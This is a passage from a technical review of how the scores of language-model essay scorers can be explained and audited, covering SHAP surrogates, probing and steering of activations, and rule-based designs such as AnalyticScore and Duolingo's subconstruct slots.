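"Cohesion strength" ranked first for all six scorers. It combines word overlap between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", which also ranked high for all six, depends only on the number of sentences. It rises by 0.2 per sentence to a maximum of 1.0 at five sentences. The panda response has three sentences, so its completeness is 0.6. Without the empty sentence C it would be 0.4, and with two more empty sentences it would be 1.0.

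The scorers for Expression and Conventions shared 17, 15 and 18 of their 20 most important features on the three items. They differed mainly in how they weighted features. Measures of vocabulary and analysis were more important for Expression, while clause length, readability and sentence control were more important for Conventions. These comparisons are approximate because SHAP values are in score points, and the researchers did not rescale them. If Expression scores varied more than Conventions scores, features would generally look more important for Expression.

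Such overlap could be legitimate, since a student who develops ideas well may also write well-formed sentences. It could also come from the raters, whose overall impression of a response may have influenced both scores they gave it. Fitting the same kind of forest to the human scores would help show whether DeBERTa learned the dependence from the raters or added it.

### Correlated features and length

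Longer responses usually have more sentences, a wider range of words and more errors. When several features rise together, a surrogate can use any of them to make nearly the same prediction. Suppose word count has an importance of 0.4 in a random forest, and the analyst adds a nearly identical feature, such as character count. The forest may divide its splits between the two, so that each has an importance of about 0.2 and both rank below a feature with 0.3, even though length matters to the scorer as much as before.

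The version of SHAP that Hemenway and Wolfe used replaces the values of some features with values from other responses, as if the features were independent. This can make the forest predict a score for an impossible response, such as one with ten sentences and a completeness of 0.2.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, although they did not build a surrogate for an LLM scorer. They collected scores for 668 written answers in medical education from 11 scoring systems, nine of which they ran with up to eight LLMs. This gave them 203 features, nearly all of them LLM outputs. They trained a classifier on these features to predict whether human raters had placed an answer in the higher or lower group. They used SHAP to explain how the classifier predicted human judgments from the LLMs' scores, so their results do not show how any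 LLM arrived at a score.

The same scoring prompt produced opposite SHAP patterns with two models. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-14B both tended to give higher scores to better answers, but a higher score from one model raised the classifier's prediction, while a higher score from the other lowered it. This can happen when two features carry much of the same information, because each feature's weight reflects only what it adds to the others. An analyst who looked only at the SHAP plot might conclude that one of the models gave higher scores to worse answers.

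High importance did not make a feature necessary either. Another score, MedScore, was among the most important, but when the researchers removed all eight versions of it, the classifier's F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives both groups equal weight) stayed at about 91%. With only those eight versions, F1 was 68%. The 91% is probably too high for new answers, because the researchers searched for the best features on the same data splits that produced the reported result. The comparison still shows that other scores could replace MedScore.

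Baumartz and colleagues also infer that the classifier relied more on content and reasoning than on surface form. That inference is weak because the two scores they cite are overall grades, which could reflect length or style as easily as reasoning.

Analysts can reduce the ambiguity by treating correlated features as one group and reporting their joint importance. They can also fit a surrogate with word count alone. If this surrogate reached an R² of 0.75 and one with all 61 features reached 0.85, length could account for most of what the larger surrogate reproduced. Hemenway and Wolfe did not include this baseline among the approaches they compared, so their results can't separate the effect of cohesion from that of the number of sentences.

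### Matching features to the rubric

Hemenway and Wolfe also measured how far the important features corresponded to the rubric. Before calculating anything, one researcher listed the features that could represent each part of the rubric. Correspondence is the share of importance that belongs to listed features, among the 15 most important ones:

correspondence = Σ importance of the listed features / Σ importance of all 15 features

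It was between 90% and 95% for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The example below uses three features, with invented importances and matches, to show how such a gap can arise.

| Feature | Importance | Part of the Expression rubric | Part of the Conventions rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion strength | 0.30 | Organization | None |
| Response completeness | 0.15 | Development | None |
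| Average clause length | 0.05 | None | Complexity control |

Correspondence is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, for Expression and 0.05/0.50, or 10%, for Conventions. The importances are the same for both, so the gap comes entirely from the lists. The real scorers also shared most of their important features, which suggests that the lists account for much of the real gap too.

Another researcher could reasonably draw up a different list. The number of sentences depends partly on where students put periods, and a response written as one long run-on sentence has a completeness of only 0.2. Cohesion strength also depends on the number of sentences, so another researcher might count it as evidence of punctuation, which would raise correspondence for Conventions from 10% to 70%. Nobody independently checked the study's lists, and the researchers designed several of the composite features with the rubrics in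 mind. They therefore describe the percentages as conditional on the lists and the available features.

The measures of grammar were also crude. One counted only selected errors in subject-verb agreement. Another, called word-form consistency, was the proportion of words identical to their dictionary form. The correct phrase "two pandas" therefore scores lower than the incorrect "two panda". Such a feature is unlikely to help a forest predict DeBERTa's scores, even if DeBERTa responds strongly to grammar.

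Suppose the analyst adds an accurate count of grammar errors, which has an importance of 0.20. The importances of cohesion strength and completeness fall to 0.15 and 0.10 because the forest had used them partly as proxies for grammar. With the new feature added to the original list, correspondence for Conventions becomes 0.25/0.50, or 50%, although the scorer has not changed.

DeBERTa may also have scored Conventions largely by the length and general quality of a response. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't use their data to distinguish this from a poor list or poor features. The low figure is therefore a reason to investigate the scorer, but it doesn't show that the scorer measures the wrong construct.

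### Features and prompted scorers

Unlike DeBERTa, prompted scorers were not trained on human scores, so they may depend on different features. According to Hemenway and Wolfe, *Opening the blackbox of LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used textual features to examine how human and AI raters weight qualities such as grammatical accuracy, vocabulary, syntax and content.

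The best evidence with detailed numbers comes from Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked psychology assignments from three British universities from 0 to 100. For 608 of the assignments, the researchers reduced 33 features, nearly all of them linguistic, to six components. They then predicted the marks from these components and the university each assignment came from. These predictors accounted for 32% to 36.5% of the variation in marks, depending on the model, but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks.

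Inconsistent human marking, which no feature could predict, may explain part of this difference. The models gave nearly the same mark each time they rescored an assignment. Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the researchers could not separate disagreement among markers from a real difference in what human and model marks depended on.

Length and information density predicted both human and machine marks. Sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones. Its coefficient was 0.34 for the models' combined mark and 0.01 for human marks. The human coefficient had a standard error of 0.17, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.34, so the human markers may have rewarded complex sentences or penalized them.

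The prompts that produced these marks gave Claude and Gemini no rubric and gave GPT-5.4 only short descriptions of the grade boundaries. The researchers chose each prompt because it produced the smallest errors on a separate set of assignments. A prompt that defined the construct might change how much a model's marks depend on sentence complexity.

These regressions are much weaker explanations than the forests. They leave about two-thirds of the variation in each model's marks unexplained, even on the assignments used to fit them. This doesn't show that prompted scorers are harder to approximate than fine-tuned ones, because the regressions were linear and used only six components. Their fidelity is similar to the lower results for the theory-based composites in the DeBERTa study. Fitting a forest to the models' marks would allow a fairer comparison.

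The relationship also depended on the university. The models' combined marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. On essays from a French language examination, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that scoring models tracked linguistic features only slightly more closely than human raters did. A testing program therefore can't assume that a surrogate fitted to one group of students' writing will describe how the scorer marks another group's.

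Several studies suggest that LLMs give more weight to language than human raters do. According to *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a Qwen model scoring 505 English essays by Chinese high school students clearly favored accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax. Human raters tolerated minor errors and emphasized content and visual presentation. In Qwen's ratings, complex vocabulary could compensate for errors in grammar and spelling.

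Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, report a related pattern for six GPT and Llama models. The models tended to score short, undeveloped essays higher than people did, and well-developed essays with minor errors lower. But they also avoided extreme scores. Any scorer that does this will overrate essays with low human scores, which are often short, and underrate those with the highest scores, even if it ignores length and errors. A surrogate fitted to the models' own scores could help separate these explanations by estimating the effect of errors among essays of similar length.

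### From a surrogate to a test of the scorer

A surrogate is most useful for choosing what to change in a paired test of the original scorer. If response completeness is unexpectedly important in the surrogate, developers can insert sentences with no content and check whether the score changes. If an accurate count of grammar errors has almost no importance for Conventions, the scorer may not be applying part of the rubric, which developers can test by adding errors.

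High overall fidelity is not enough to explain an individual student's score. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of one point, a surrogate with an R² of 0.81 has a typical error of about 0.44 points (the square root of 0.19), which could easily change a score after rounding. Even at an R² of 0.95, the typical error is about 0.22 points. Fidelity may also be lower for some groups, such as students still learning English, so analysts should check it for each group and read the responses with the largest errors.

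A close match also doesn't show that the scorer and the surrogate compute the same thing. Suppose that a scorer of the panda item gives credit for each relevant comparison, and that students who make more comparisons also write more sentences. A surrogate that only counts sentences could then reproduce most of the scores. But if a developer split one long sentence into two without adding an idea, only the surrogate's prediction would rise.

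## Examining the model's internal activations

Anyone with a scoring model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a response. Recording them shows the model's calculation more directly than a surrogate does. Probing tests what information the activations contain, and steering changes them to measure the effect on the score.

### Activations and layers

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Small models have a few dozen layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the numbers it produces are its activations. These activations differ from one student response to the next, although the model's weights stay the same.

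Researchers usually record activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the score. These activations can contain information from the rubric and from all three sentences of the panda response. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer produces 131,072 activations at that token.

### Probing

To find out whether activations contain information about quality, an analyst fits a probe, a simple formula that predicts the human score from the activations at one layer:

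predicted score = b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_k a_k

Each *a* is an activation, and each *w* is one of the probe's weights, not the model's. A layer often has far more activations than the analyst has scored responses, so an ordinary regression could fit the scores perfectly by chance. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large weights. The analyst then tests the probe on responses that were not used to fit it.

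*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to brain imaging, where researchers infer from a scan what information the brain represents. Each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, but an analyst can record every activation in a language model exactly.

In an early study, *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023) looked for readable concepts in essay scorers without fitting probes to scores. They examined four fine-tuned models, one each for organization, main idea, support and language. They condensed thousands of activations into at most 125 groups whose members rose and fell together, then looked for correlations between these groups and measurable features of the essays. For the organization scorer, 41% of the features that correlated with its groups described rhetorical structure,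 such as a contrast between two clauses, compared with 23% for the main idea scorer. This difference fits the traits the two models score, but all four scorers also had groups that correlated with simple counts, especially the number of paragraphs.

Some groups correlated with the ethnic and economic makeup of the students' schools. Fiacco and colleagues thought the scorers were more likely responding to the topic than showing bias, because certain schools were the only source of essays on certain questions. The correlations could not show which explanation was right. Matches also required a correlation of only 0.2, and in the smallest comparison, with 72 essays, about 9% of unrelated pairs would reach that by chance.

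In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied probes to newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Each prompt contained the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate one trait. They fitted a probe to every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and tested it on essays answering a question not used for fitting. The best heads reached an average QWK of 0.654 for Qwen and 0.652 for Llama. These figures are inflated because the researchers picked the best head, out of 1,024 in Llama's case, by its results on the test essays.

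Their comparison of prompts is more informative. When they removed the question and the instruction from the prompt, Llama's average fell from 0.652 to 0.527. The information a probe can recover therefore depends partly on what the model is prompted to evaluate. Zuo, You and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Scores*, also found recoverable information about essay quality in eight LLMs, using essays in English and Portuguese.

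### Information that the scorer may not use

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information when it scores. Suppose one activation rises with the number of words in the panda response, and another rises when the student contrasts the animals with the python. Students who include the contrast also tend to write more, so a probe could predict human scores well from the second activation. If the model's later layers compute its score from the first activation, the contrast itself has no effect on that score.

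*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes using an association to justify a claim about control as a mistake. Work on LLM judges suggests that the distinction between association and control matters in practice. According to *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), what a judge represents internally can differ greatly from what its verdict reveals. *Beyond the Surface* reports that the middle-to-upper layers of these judges often match human judgments better than the final layer does.

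### Steering

Steering tests for an effect by changing the activations. For the panda item, an analyst could average the activations for responses that state a difference, subtract the average for versions without one, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction *d*, which the analyst adds while the model scores another response:

new activations = old activations + α × m × d

Here *m* is the typical length (norm) of the activation vector at that layer, and α sets the strength of the push. If the score rises, the model's later layers respond to something in that direction. That could be response length rather than the difference between the animals, because responses that state a difference may also be longer. The analyst therefore needs to compare this result with those from a push of the same size in a random direction and a push in the direction for another criterion.

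*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists two limits of the method: it requires high-quality directions, and it is unclear how well its results generalize.

### Six criteria in 25 models

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used both procedures to test whether scorers treat the criteria in a rubric separately. They studied 25 downloadable base models with up to 10.31 billion weights. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions, and the researchers chose them so that such training would not affect the results. The models scored 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each response one overall score.

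The researchers first fitted ridge probes at every layer, leaving out one response at a time and predicting its score from the rest. The table gives the R² at each model's best layer, averaged over the 25 models. The last column gives the number of models whose best-layer probe did better than probes fitted to shuffled scores, after correcting for the number of layers tried.

| Task | Responses | Average words | Mean peak R² | Models above chance |
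|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, short answers | 21 | 47 | 0.432 | 9 of 25 |
| Part 2, opinion emails | 24 | 117 | 0.633 | 22 of 25 |
| Part 3, essay | 30 | 214 | 0.773 | 25 of 25 |

The rise from Part 1 to Part 3 has several possible causes. Longer responses contain more evidence of quality, but the longer tasks also had more responses for fitting the probes and a finer scoring scale. The probes may also be partly detecting response length, which a comparison with shuffled scores does not rule out. The signal usually weakened toward the end of the model, and the final layer's R² was typically about a third below the peak. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the final layer's probe predicted scores less accurately than guessing the average would.

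To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B make 26 high-scoring responses worse on one criterion at a time. The criteria were grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, task relevance, and argument relevance, although no task used all six. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 altered responses with its original, knowing that only one criterion was supposed to have changed, and both named the right one every time. The intended change was therefore recognizable, but other things may have changed too. In one printed example, the version with spelling errors also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences.

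Each criterion's direction was the average activations for the original responses minus the average for versions made worse on that criterion. In the two longer tasks, a criterion's direction usually resembled its own direction in another task more than it resembled the directions for other criteria in the same task. In Part 1, the reverse was true. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity between the directions for grammar and argument relevance was −0.10, so the models represented those two quite separately. The similarity was 0.49 for grammar and vocabulary, 0.61 for cohesion and vocabulary, and 1.00 for grammar and spelling, which could be compared only in Part 1.

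The researchers then added a direction while the model scored an altered response and measured the change in the expected score. If the model applied the criteria separately, a response with bad grammar should gain more from the grammar direction than from the vocabulary direction, because its vocabulary was already good.

The matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.168 to 0.359 points for five of the six criteria and had no detectable effect for the sixth, argument relevance. But mismatched directions raised scores almost as much. Across 74,304 paired comparisons, the advantage of the matching direction was only 0.0074 points, about 1.7% of its effect. The researchers had defined a practically meaningful advantage as more than 0.05 points or more than 10% of the effect.

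Several controls tested whether the method had made the advantage look smaller than it was. A random push lowered the score by 0.101 points, so not every disturbance raised it. A direction fitted to predict the human scores raised it by 0.130 points, less than the directions for the criteria did. The table gives the average change in score for three other comparisons.

| Directions | Matching | Mismatched |
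|---|---|---|
| Without the component shared by all criteria in the task | −0.093 | −0.100 |
| Without the overlap between the two criteria compared, relative to a random push | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| The most reliably measured quarter | 0.670 | 0.605 |

In the first row, neither direction raised the score more than a random push did, which suggests that most of the earlier increase came from the shared component. In the second row, both directions still raised the score, by similar amounts.

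The third row gives less support to the conclusion that the directions are interchangeable, because its gap of 0.065 points exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses, so noise may have hidden a real advantage. Individual comparisons are also imprecise. For grammar against vocabulary, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from −0.018 to 0.112 points.

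### Merged criteria and the halo effect

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control instead of independent ones, and they offer two explanations. The models may merge criteria that the rubric separates, or they may reproduce the halo effect, a well-documented pattern in which a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate traits. For example, a rater who admires an essay's argument may overlook its comma errors.

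The study had only overall human scores, so it cannot separate these explanations. The halo explanation seems less likely for base models, which were not trained on these raters' scores, although their training text may have included graded essays. It is more plausible for scorers fine-tuned on trait scores, such as the DeBERTa models for Expression and Conventions, which may have learned the halo effect from their raters' scores.

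Human raters could help settle the question by scoring the altered responses on every criterion. If they lowered the vocabulary score when only the grammar was worse, that would be a halo effect. Even if a model had learned this pattern from people, its separate trait scores would be less informative to students than they appear.

The control may also be less shared than it seems, because the researchers measured the effect on only one overall score. Suppose a scorer stores grammar as one number and vocabulary as another, and adds the two. Raising either number by 1 raises the total by 1, whichever quality the response lacks, so the mismatched direction works as well as the matching one. Removing the average of the two directions from either one leaves a push that raises one number and lowers the other equally, so the total does not change, which resembles the result in the first row of the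 table.

The similarity between directions is better evidence of merging, but some of it may come from Llama's rewriting. If Llama changed the style of every response in the same way, that change would appear in every direction. Having Llama rewrite some responses without making them worse would show how much of the similarity comes from this. A clearer steering test would have the model score each criterion separately. The grammar direction should then raise the grammar score more than the vocabulary score.

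The models were also weak scorers. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, and no model reached 0.8. Even in the seven models with a correlation of at least 0.6, the advantage of the matching direction was only 0.011 points. Every model received the same grading prompt, and the researchers steered only one layer at a time. The results may not apply to larger models or to the instruction-trained and fine-tuned ones that a testing program would probably use.

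### Evidence from other models

For instruction-trained scorers, the evidence about separate traits comes from probing. Chi and colleagues compared the directions for different traits in two chat models and a model trained to reason, without steering any of them. For five of the eight essay questions, the average similarity between directions was above 0.8 in all three models. But they computed these directions from human trait scores, which tend to rise and fall together, so the directions could overlap even in a model that distinguishes the traits.

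Zuo and colleagues did intervene, and they identified individual "essay scoring neurons" whose activations correlate strongly with essay scores and whose behavior is sensitive to the intervention. These neurons were more often in deeper layers for longer essays. In the BESTEP study, by contrast, the signal for the shortest task tended to peak in late layers, but it was too weak in most models to locate the peak reliably, and the two studies measured different things.

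*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies directions in LLM judges' activations that are associated with scoring bias, and reports that intervening on them affects the judges' scores. Measurements along these directions also predicted when a judge would fail on three unfamiliar benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If similar measurements could predict failures in scoring student writing, a testing program could use them to send doubtful scores to human raters.

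A sparse autoencoder can help an analyst find concepts without choosing them in advance. One activation can mix several kinds of information, so the autoencoder, a small separate network, learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a set that may contain 65,536. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as a comparison between two animals, but *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) notes that different autoencoders can divide the same information into different features.

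The applications closest to essay scoring involve other kinds of text. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) found features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models that predict the quality of research. As with a probe, the model may not use these features when it assigns a score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into a reward model, which scores AI-written answers by how well they match human preferences. This let them attribute each score directly to features. A scorer of student writing built this way would give reviewers a list of features to compare with the rubric, though they would still have to check what each feature responds to.

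### Auditing a scorer

A testing program that reports separate trait scores could adapt these methods to its own scorer:

1. Make versions of real responses that are worse on one criterion, and other versions with new wording but the same quality. Have raters score every criterion on all of them.
2. Have the model score each criterion, and check whether it lowers only the score for the criterion that changed.
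3. Fit probes for each criterion to the activations, and compare their predictions with those from word count alone.
4. Steer with each direction and with random pushes of the same size, and record the scores for all the criteria. Decide beforehand how large an advantage would matter.

The first two steps need only an API and may be enough to show that the trait scores are not independent. In that case, the program could report only an overall score, try a separate prompt for each trait, or choose a design whose structure keeps the trait scores separate.

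The last two steps require the weights, and they can help find the cause. Suppose the grammar score barely falls when the grammar gets worse. If a probe can still detect the errors, the model represents them but does not use them properly in the score, and a better prompt or fine-tuning may help. If no probe can detect them, the program may need a different model. The program would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt, because the activations depend on both.

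## Building scorers whose steps can be inspected

Developers can reduce the need for explanations after the fact by using the language model only to detect defined pieces of evidence, then computing the score from them with a simple rule that anyone can read. For the panda item, the model would detect whether the student states that pythons eat many kinds of prey, and the rule would set the score. This approach addresses a problem seen in the NAEP challenge, where accurate scorers came without satisfactory explanations.

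### Four principles

Kim and colleagues begin with what different groups need from explanations of scores. Test takers need reasons to trust a score, a way to get errors corrected and, in classroom practice, feedback on how their work differs from the goal. Test developers need to know what evidence the scorer detects reliably, which parts they can reuse for other items, and where bias enters. Teachers, administrators and policymakers need evidence that the scoring covers the construct. They drew these needs from the assessment literature and acknowledge that field studies still have to confirm them.

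They derive four principles from these needs:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The explanation accurately reflects the computation behind the score |
| Grounded | The features are understandable elements that a person can identify in the student's work and the task |
| Traceable | Each step performs a specific piece of reasoning on clearly specified inputs |
| Interchangeable | A person can carry out any step and replace the scorer's result |

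The researchers believe that the rationales and chains of thought LLMs write fail the first principle, and that feature importances, attribution maps and confidence ratings fail the other three. For example, a Shapley value of 1.5 for sentence A may be an accurate measurement, but it is not a step in the scoring, so a reviewer who disagrees with it has nothing to correct. The researchers also consider the similarity between two embeddings a poor feature, because people cannot easily put a value such as 0.83 into words.

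The four principles concern whether people can examine a scorer's reasoning, not whether that reasoning is sound. For example, a rule that gave one point for each animal a student named would satisfy all four.

### How AnalyticScore works

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to show that a scorer can follow these principles. It scores answers of one to five sentences in three phases:

1. **Extract components.** An LLM reads about 1,000 student responses and lists 15 short statements that many students make and that distinguish their responses from others. Each statement must contain a single idea. The LLM does not see any human scores, and test developers can edit the list.
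2. **Label the response.** For each component, an LLM decides whether the response contains a full paraphrase, a partial one or none. It repeats the decision until one label has come up three times. The software discards the reasoning that the model writes along the way.
3. **Compute the score.** Ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting ordered categories, learns a weight for every label of every component from responses that people have scored. It also learns the thresholds between scores.

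To score a new response, the software adds the weights for its labels and checks which thresholds the total falls between. This example uses three components and invented weights:

| Component | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas each eat almost only one plant | Full | +1.8 |
| Pythons eat a wide variety of prey | Partial | +0.6 |
| Pythons are generalists | Absent | −0.4 |

The total is 2.0, which gives a score of 2 with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If a reviewer decides that "many kinds of animals" in sentence B means the same as "a wide variety of prey", that component gets a full label, which has a weight of +1.4. The reviewer can then work out on paper that the total rises to 2.8 and the score becomes 3.

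Only the differences between a component's weights affect the score, so the weight of −0.4 is not necessarily a penalty. If developers added 0.4 to all three weights for that component and to every threshold, no score would change.

The corrected score is wrong under the rubric in the seven-part prompt, which reserves a 3 for students who explicitly connect the likeness and the difference. The rule is at fault because none of its components represents that connection. Such a component is unlikely to emerge because the extraction prompt instructs the LLM not to join two ideas with words such as "because" or "and". Developers could add the connection by hand, or cap the score at 2 when a response lacks it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may miss the logic of complex items, but here a reviewer can at least see what is missing.

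The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from them. Kim and colleagues also require that a reader be able to find each concept in the response. "Understands adaptation" would not qualify, because the reader would have to infer it. AnalyticScore's rule receives only the labels, but AutoSCORE lacks this bottleneck because its second model call still receives the student's response.

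### Accuracy on ten items

Kim and colleagues tested the system on ASAP-SAS, a public collection of American students' short answers to ten science and reading items. The table gives average agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

| Scorer | All items | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, few-shot prompt | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
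| AnalyticScore, labels from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from a fine-tuned Llama | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Best opaque scorer, a Llama fine-tuned with the rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Two human raters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

AnalyticScore was on average 0.06 below the best opaque scorer, but the gap varied widely between items. On one science item, AnalyticScore matched the best result of any method, at 0.86. On one reading item, it reached 0.59, while the best opaque scorer reached 0.77.

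AnalyticScore fitted its weights to more than 1,000 human-scored responses per item, while GPT-4.1 was given ten examples for each score. AnalyticScore's advantage over GPT-4.1 therefore does not show that dividing the task improves an LLM's scoring. Even with fewer examples, GPT-4.1 did better on two of the ten items. An assessment program with no scored responses for a new item would have to collect them or set the weights by judgment.

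Labeling is also expensive because each response needs at least 45 model calls, with at least three decisions on each of 15 components. To reduce the cost, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to label 10,000 pairs of responses and components, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the results. Fine-tuning raised the average QWK with Llama's labels from 0.58 to 0.71.

### The labels are still LLM judgments

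AnalyticScore's explanation shows exactly how the labels produced the score, but nobody can see why the LLM labeled sentence B "partial". If the LLM recognizes paraphrases less reliably in non-native English, the rule will turn the LLM's errors into lower scores. Critics can therefore object that the design only moves the opaque judgment to an earlier step.

People can check each label and replace it. Deciding whether a short answer contains one statement is a much narrower task than scoring the whole answer. To test LLMs on this task, Kim and colleagues had seven people label 50 pairs of responses and components in each subject area, and took the majority label. The fine-tuned Llama agreed with the majority at a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well in the first two areas but reached only about 0.53 in literature.

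The fine-tuned Llama was weakest on the "partial" label, where its F1 was only about 0.2 in each area (1 is perfect). People rarely used the label, applying it to about 4% of the science pairs. The researchers attribute the low F1 to the label's ambiguity as well as its rarity.

These results are less certain than they look. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are about 0.01 wide, far too narrow for 50 pairs. In literature, o4-mini's agreement with the human labels was only about 0.50, while the Llama model trained on o4-mini's labels reached 0.81. A small sample could easily produce such a gap.

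Checking labels also takes time. The annotators spent 2.5 to 3.5 hours on 150 pairs, or at least a minute on each. At that rate, checking all 15 labels for one response would take at least 15 minutes, though a reviewer who read the response only once would be faster. Graders in the attention study described earlier scored a whole short answer in under a minute. Reviewers could therefore realistically check every label for appeals and audit samples, but not for every response.

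Correcting labels can also create unfairness, because the regression learns its weights from the LLM's labels. If the LLM often labels full statements "partial", the weight for "partial" rises to compensate. A student whose label is corrected on appeal then gets the full weight, while others with the same answer and error keep the partial one. When reviewers find a repeated error, the program should relabel all the affected responses and refit the weights.

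The reply to the objection is strong for a single appeal, where someone reads one response closely, but it does not help a student whose idea is missing from the list of components. For example, a student might contrast the cold-blooded python with the two warm-blooded mammals, a valid difference that few others may mention. If none of the 15 components covers it, the score can be too low even when every label is accurate. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the components matched the constructs. Developers can reduce this risk by adding correct but uncommon answers to the list and by sending responses that match few components to human raters.

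### Separate slots in the Duolingo English Test

Essays are harder to reduce to a list of statements. The Duolingo English Test, an online test that universities use in admissions, instead divides the writing skill it measures into parts called subconstructs. Huang and colleagues describe this design, citing a 2026 report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai. Any feature that comes from an LLM contributes to only one subconstruct, so the model can affect the total score only through that subconstruct. Developers can measure how much each subconstruct contributes to the total.

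The test's technical manual, by Duolingo (2025), gives an example of a feature for each writing subconstruct:

| Subconstruct | Example feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between the embeddings of the question and the response |
| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 from a language model fine-tuned on expert ratings |
| Lexis (vocabulary) | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average depth of the grammatical structure of the sentences |

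The content feature is of a type that Kim and colleagues consider poorly grounded. The coherence rating has a clear name, but the model may respond to something other than coherence. For example, grammar errors could lower the rating and so count twice. The slot limits how much the rating can change the total, but it doesn't prevent this double counting. The finding that criteria shared control inside base models is a reason to test for it, although Duolingo's model is fine-tuned.

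The design appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. Automated writing scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings, compared with 0.87 between human raters. The comparison somewhat favors the automated scorer, because the 0.85 figure uses human ratings averaged over a session and the 0.87 figure uses ratings of single responses. The similar correlations cannot show that the scorer weighs the same subconstructs as the raters, though Duolingo takes them as evidence that it does. A scorer that uses only essay length can also agree with raters.

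The main drawback is the labor of building features for every subconstruct, maintaining separate scoring models for different tasks, and collecting expert ratings to train them. Test takers see little of the resulting detail. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) explains the criteria and comments on sample answers, but the test reports only one writing subscore, so students can't tell whether vocabulary or coherence lowered it.

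Automated item generation and scoring may also limit how fully the test can represent academic language proficiency, as Cushing (2025) argues in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*. This criticism concerns the whole test rather than the slots, and ETS, which published it, owns the competing TOEFL.

### Subtrait scores

Researchers at Pearson, a testing company, divide writing more finely into subtraits, which are narrow parts of a trait, such as transitions within organization. On the 225 responses in the prototype by Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's QWK with human scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 across eight subtraits, while the QWK between two human raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.68. The model seldom gave the lowest or highest scores, and the researchers concluded that the method was not yet viable for high-stakes tests. The human raters also had a hard task, because they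 scored responses to many items mixed together and could not see the question beside each response.

A follow-up study, *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* (Bruno and Becker, 2025), combined subtrait scores with a visible rule, a linear regression. Three small LLMs scored grade 8 stories on five subtraits, each a part of an American writing standard. For each of six items, Bruno and Becker then fitted a regression that predicts the human score from the five subtrait scores. The table gives each subtrait's average share of the regression weights.

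| Subtrait | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and characters | 24% | 13% | 19% |
| Narrative techniques | 34% | 30% | 17% |
| Transitions | 17% | 30% | 16% |
| Descriptive language | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| Conclusion | 16% | 13% | 1% |

A writing teacher with no training in machine learning could see that the last column looks wrong. Gemma's scores also predicted the human scores worst, with an average QWK of just under 0.6, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o mini and 0.78 for Llama.

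Gemma's conclusion score got a weight of exactly zero in five of the six items, and the weights do not show why. The conclusion scores may have been too inaccurate to help, or Gemma's other scores may already have contained the same information. The researchers also barred negative weights to make the rule easier to read, so a zero could also mean that higher conclusion scores went with lower human scores. The study had no human subtrait scores to check Gemma's against.

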